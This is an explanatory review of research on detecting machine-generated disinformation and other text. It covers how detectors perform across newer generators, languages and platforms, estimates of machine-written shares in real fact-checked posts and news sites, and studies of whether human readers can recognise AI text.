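The findings have held for news articles by models released up to August 2024, which detectors caught about as often as articles by the original models. They have held less well for social media posts by more recent models. In English, three fine-tuned detectors caught on average 37% of the posts written by one version of Google's Gemma 3. Machines seem to have written about 2% of the real disinformation that researchers have examined. Detectors flag accurate news as machine-written almost as often as false news.

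### Newer articles on the same narratives

The closest follow-up, from the same institute in Bratislava, is *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024). Zugecova, Macko and colleagues first ran three detectors on the original 1,273 texts. One was Gemma-2-9b, a nine-billion-parameter Google language model that they had fine-tuned on English texts from a detection competition. The others were detection-longformer and the statistical detector Binoculars. They again chose each threshold with the Youden index, but this time they kept the thresholds fixed when they applied them to 2,268 new articles.

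The new articles cover six of the original 20 narratives, including the Bucha massacre and the supposed American bio-labs in Ukraine. Six models generated them in the second half of 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27b, Mistral-Nemo, and two from the original study, Falcon and Vicuna. A third of the requests mentioned no audience, a third only named one (such as parents or European conservatives), and the rest named one and described it in detail.

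| Detector | Macro F1, original texts | AUC, original texts | New articles caught, no audience | New articles caught, detailed audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.97 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| detection-longformer | 0.74 | 0.97 | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.74 | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| Average | | | 90.9% | 87.7% |

Gemma is a far larger model than the best ELECTRA detector, but on the original texts its macro F1 was only 0.01 higher and its AUC was the same. Detection-longformer's AUC of 0.97 is higher than any average of its earlier figures. This fits the suspicion that the original team calculated those figures from labels instead of scores.

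The newer articles were not harder to detect. Macro F1 and AUC scores imply that Gemma caught 94% to 97% of the original 1,200 machine-written articles, detection-longformer about 90%, and Binoculars 54% to 63%. All three did about as well or better on the new articles that mentioned no audience. The choice of generators may partly explain this, since the new set leaves out weak models such as OPT-IML-Max and Curie, whose text several detectors struggled with. It also has no generator that wrote very short articles. The average lengths range from 284 to 478 words, compared with 122 for Curie.

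Tailoring an article to an audience lowered the average detection rate by about three percentage points. Most of the drop came from one detector, detection-longformer, while the Gemma detector missed three of the 756 articles in each group. Zugecova and colleagues speculate that detectors are rarely trained on tailored text, but warn that something else, such as the longer prompts, could explain the drop. About 13% of the texts were refusals, mostly from Gemma-2-27b, and these seemed slightly harder to detect than ordinary articles.

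The new set contains no human-written texts, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. But Gemma's threshold was 0.9995 on a scale that ends at 1, which suggests that some human-written articles in the original set also scored very high.

### More languages and newer generators

Dominik Macko, one of the original six authors, later moved from English articles to social media posts in ten languages. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) used 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to write 17,280 posts for Mastodon, Telegram and X. Half the posts supported the same six narratives and half argued against them. He set the detection thresholds on a separate collection of human and machine texts, which is closer to real use than setting them on the test texts.

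Three fine-tuned detectors caught 77% of the posts on average. The rate varied moderately by language, from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian, and much more by generator.

| Generator | Average length in words | Caught, ten languages | Caught, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 183 | 96% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 115 | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 171 | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 238 | 56% | 37% |

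Short posts are harder to detect in general, and posts for X had the lowest detection rate of the three platforms. But length can't explain the differences in the table, because of these four generators, Gemma-3-27B wrote the longest posts and Llama-3.3-70B the shortest. Better writing explains some of the differences. When Macko set aside refusals and garbled texts, the detectors caught 93% of the posts that other language models rated unsuited to their platform and 67% of those rated best suited. Yet Llama-3.3-70B also wrote well, and the detectors caught nearly all of its English posts. Perhaps its style is closer to that of the models in the detectors' training data.

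This test also lacks human-written counterparts. Macko and Kopal (2025) include them in *CEAID*, which has equal numbers of human-written and machine-generated news articles and social media posts in seven Central European languages. Their best detector, a small Llama model they fine-tuned on German, Polish and Hungarian, had an AUC of 0.98. Statistical detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.79. Detection-longformer, trained on English, scored 0.56, barely better than guessing. The best detectors in the original study had learned from texts that resembled the test articles, and the *CEAID* results suggest that the training texts also need to be in similar languages, though not necessarily the same ones. The fine-tuned Llama detector scored 0.98 on Slovak and 0.96 on Slovenian, neither of which was in its training data.

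Detectors again did better on news than on social media, with a best AUC of 0.995 on news and 0.951 on social media. Deliberately altering a text to evade detection lowered most detectors' scores, and fine-tuned detectors were generally the most robust.

Statistical detectors may not remain weak outside English. *Luminol-AIDetect*, a 2026 paper, describes one that compares how predictable a text is before and after shuffling. The paper reports that, in a test on 18 languages from MULTITuDE, this detector missed about 9% of machine-written texts on average, with almost no false positives. It also reports that Binoculars and a similar detector largely failed the test, especially on non-Latin scripts.

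Most of this multilingual work uses old generators. In July 2026 the Kempelen Institute (KInIT) published *Výskumná správa o optimalizovanej architektúre systému na detekciu strojovo-generovaného textu* (a research report on optimising the design of a system for detecting machine-generated text), which compares designs for Central Europe. It recommends a separate detector for each language, mainly because this makes new languages easy to add. The choice of design changed the AUC by no more than about 0.01 on the Central European benchmark. The machine texts came from models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, so the comparison gives little idea of how well any of these designs would detect text from a 2026 model.

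Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, but with a different kind of detector. They asked 15 general-purpose language models whether a person or a machine had written each text. The same 15 models had written 15,000 of the texts, and people had written the other 1,000.

| Models acting as detector | Missed, text from 2023–24 models | Missed, text from 2024–25 models | Missed, text from 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
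|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84% | 83% | 82% | 13% |
| 2024–25 | 40% | 40% | 48% | 37% |
| 2026 | 7% | 6% | 13% | 4% |

Text from the 2026 models was harder to detect for all but the oldest detectors, and Claude Opus 4.7's was the hardest on average. But the detectors improved much more than the generators did. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged an F1 score of 99.2%. The texts were short pieces on general subjects, not disinformation. The human-written ones came from a public dataset that the newest models may have seen in training, so the low false positive rate might not hold for human writing they haven't seen.

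The original study, its English follow-up and the ten-language study tested no Claude or Gemini model on disinformation, and no OpenAI model later than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The newest models they used to generate text were open-weight models from 2025. The newest models in Yuan and colleagues' analysis, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from earlier in 2026, and their makers have since replaced them.

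### How much real disinformation do machines write?

All of these texts came from researchers. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko and six colleagues instead examined MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts in many languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. Their detectors flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021, 1.85% of those from 2023, and 2.15% of those from 2024, though the 2024 data end in March.

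The researchers used two versions of Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned on different datasets, as detectors. They counted a post as machine-written only if one detector gave it a probability of exactly 1.0 and the other gave it a probability above 0.0. For Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, they ignored scores of 1.0 from one detector because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in those languages.

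They argued that the flags were reliable because, on five labelled test sets, at least 93% of the texts flagged under this rule were machine-written. Applying that lowest rate to the 1.85%, they concluded with high confidence that language models had generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts.

This step doesn't work, because precision depends on how common machine text is, and machines wrote at least half of every test set. The next table shows the precision implied by each test set's error rates if the rule flagged 1.85% of posts.

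| Test set | Machine-written share | False positive rate | Precision measured | Precision implied for the 2023 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULTITuDE (news) | 89% | 0.93% | 99.9% | 50% |
| MultiSocial (social media) | 87% | 1.08% | 99.7% | 43% |
| SemEval (essays and news) | 52% | 5.79% | 94.9% | impossible |
| GenAI (mixed) | 51% | 0.25% | 99.6% | 87% |
| MIX (mixed) | 50% | 4.76% | 93.6% | impossible |

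The 93% comes from the last row. With the false positive rate in that row, the rule would have flagged nearly 5% of the posts even if people had written all of them, so that rate can't apply to MultiClaim. MultiSocial is the most similar collection, and its error rates imply that more than half of the flags were wrong.

The rise over time is much better evidence. Few people were using language models to write posts in 2021, so the 0.93% from that year is a rough measure of how often the rule flags posts for other reasons. The researchers suggest this for the earliest years, and mention machine translation as a possible cause besides error. If nothing else changed, the extra 0.92 percentage points in 2023 came from language models. With about 25,000 posts a year, the rule flagged roughly 230 posts in 2021 and 460 in 2023, a difference too large to explain by chance.

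The extra flags still have to be adjusted for the machine-written posts that the rule missed. Visokay and colleagues recommend treating a detector's score as a noisy measurement and not as a label. They cite work that uses a standard correction for this, known as Rogan-Gladen:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The rule caught 50% of machine texts in MultiSocial and 74% in MULTITuDE. If the false positive rate is 0.93%, the formula gives a machine-written share of 1.3% to 1.9% for 2023 and 1.7% to 2.5% for early 2024. The published figure of 1.7% is therefore plausible, but "at least" is too strong.

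However, the rule flagged 4.7% of Polish posts and 4.2% of French ones, far more than average, so a collection with more Polish and French posts in 2023 than in 2021 would show a rise even if nobody had used a language model. The published figures break the posts down by year and by language, but not by both together.

Hanley and Durumeric (2024) found a similar rise in an earlier study of news websites, *Machine-Made Media*. They classified 15.46 million English articles published between January 2022 and May 2023 by 1,059 misinformation sites and 2,015 mainstream ones. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of a sample of human-written articles from 2015. Raising the threshold to 0.98 reduced that rate to 1%, but the detector then caught only 64% of articles that ChatGPT had rewritten.

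The share of flagged articles rose from 0.39% to 2.22% on misinformation sites and from 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream sites. The starting figures mean little because they are below the detector's false positive rate, but the increases are informative, and they were largest on the least popular sites of both kinds. Hanley and Durumeric also searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as an AI language model". They found almost no articles containing such phrases in early 2022 and nearly six a day by the end of April 2023, though some of those may have been reports about ChatGPT that quoted it.

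### Machine authorship is a poor sign of falsehood

*Beyond speculation* also covers English news articles about US elections from 2023, which GPT-4 labelled real or fake and people then reviewed. The two-detector rule flagged 2.61% of the real articles and 3.27% of the fake ones, so removing every flagged article would leave about 97% of the fake ones in place. If half of all articles were fake, a flagged article would have a 56% chance of being fake, only slightly higher than an unflagged one.

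In MultiClaim, the rule flagged 1.36% of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those they had rated true. The second figure represents six of just 786 posts, so the apparently bigger difference is uncertain.

Legitimate publishers have meanwhile adopted language models on a large scale. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. This is several times the share in any of the disinformation collections, although the detectors and dates differ too much for a direct comparison.

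False alarms probably account for little of the 9.1%, since an independent evaluation put Pangram's false positive rate at 0.08%. Other detectors also raise few false alarms on professional news. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested several of them on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, before GPT models existed. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.04% and GPTZero 0.12%, while Fast-DetectGPT, another statistical detector, flagged about 3%. These rates are far lower than the 8% at which the best ELECTRA detector wrongly flagged human-written disinformation. Edited newspaper prose may be easier to recognise as human than articles from conspiracy sites, so the low error rates on the *Post* may not carry over to fringe sites.

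### Can readers tell?

Most people do little better than chance at recognising machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) showed news fragments to 1,054 participants, who rated on a sliding scale how likely each was to have been written by a person or a machine. The ratings for human and machine texts did not differ significantly for any of the six generators, from the small Gemma 7B to GPT-4o.

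The study is weaker than its size suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if the 2,318 judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing, and the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The published counts are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report that 1,054 people each judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, not 2,318.

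But other research points the same way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written short self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites a study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In one experiment listed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, 63 university lecturers in Germany correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

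Whether people can recognize AI-generated text seems to depend on their experience with language models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which people who use these models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away.
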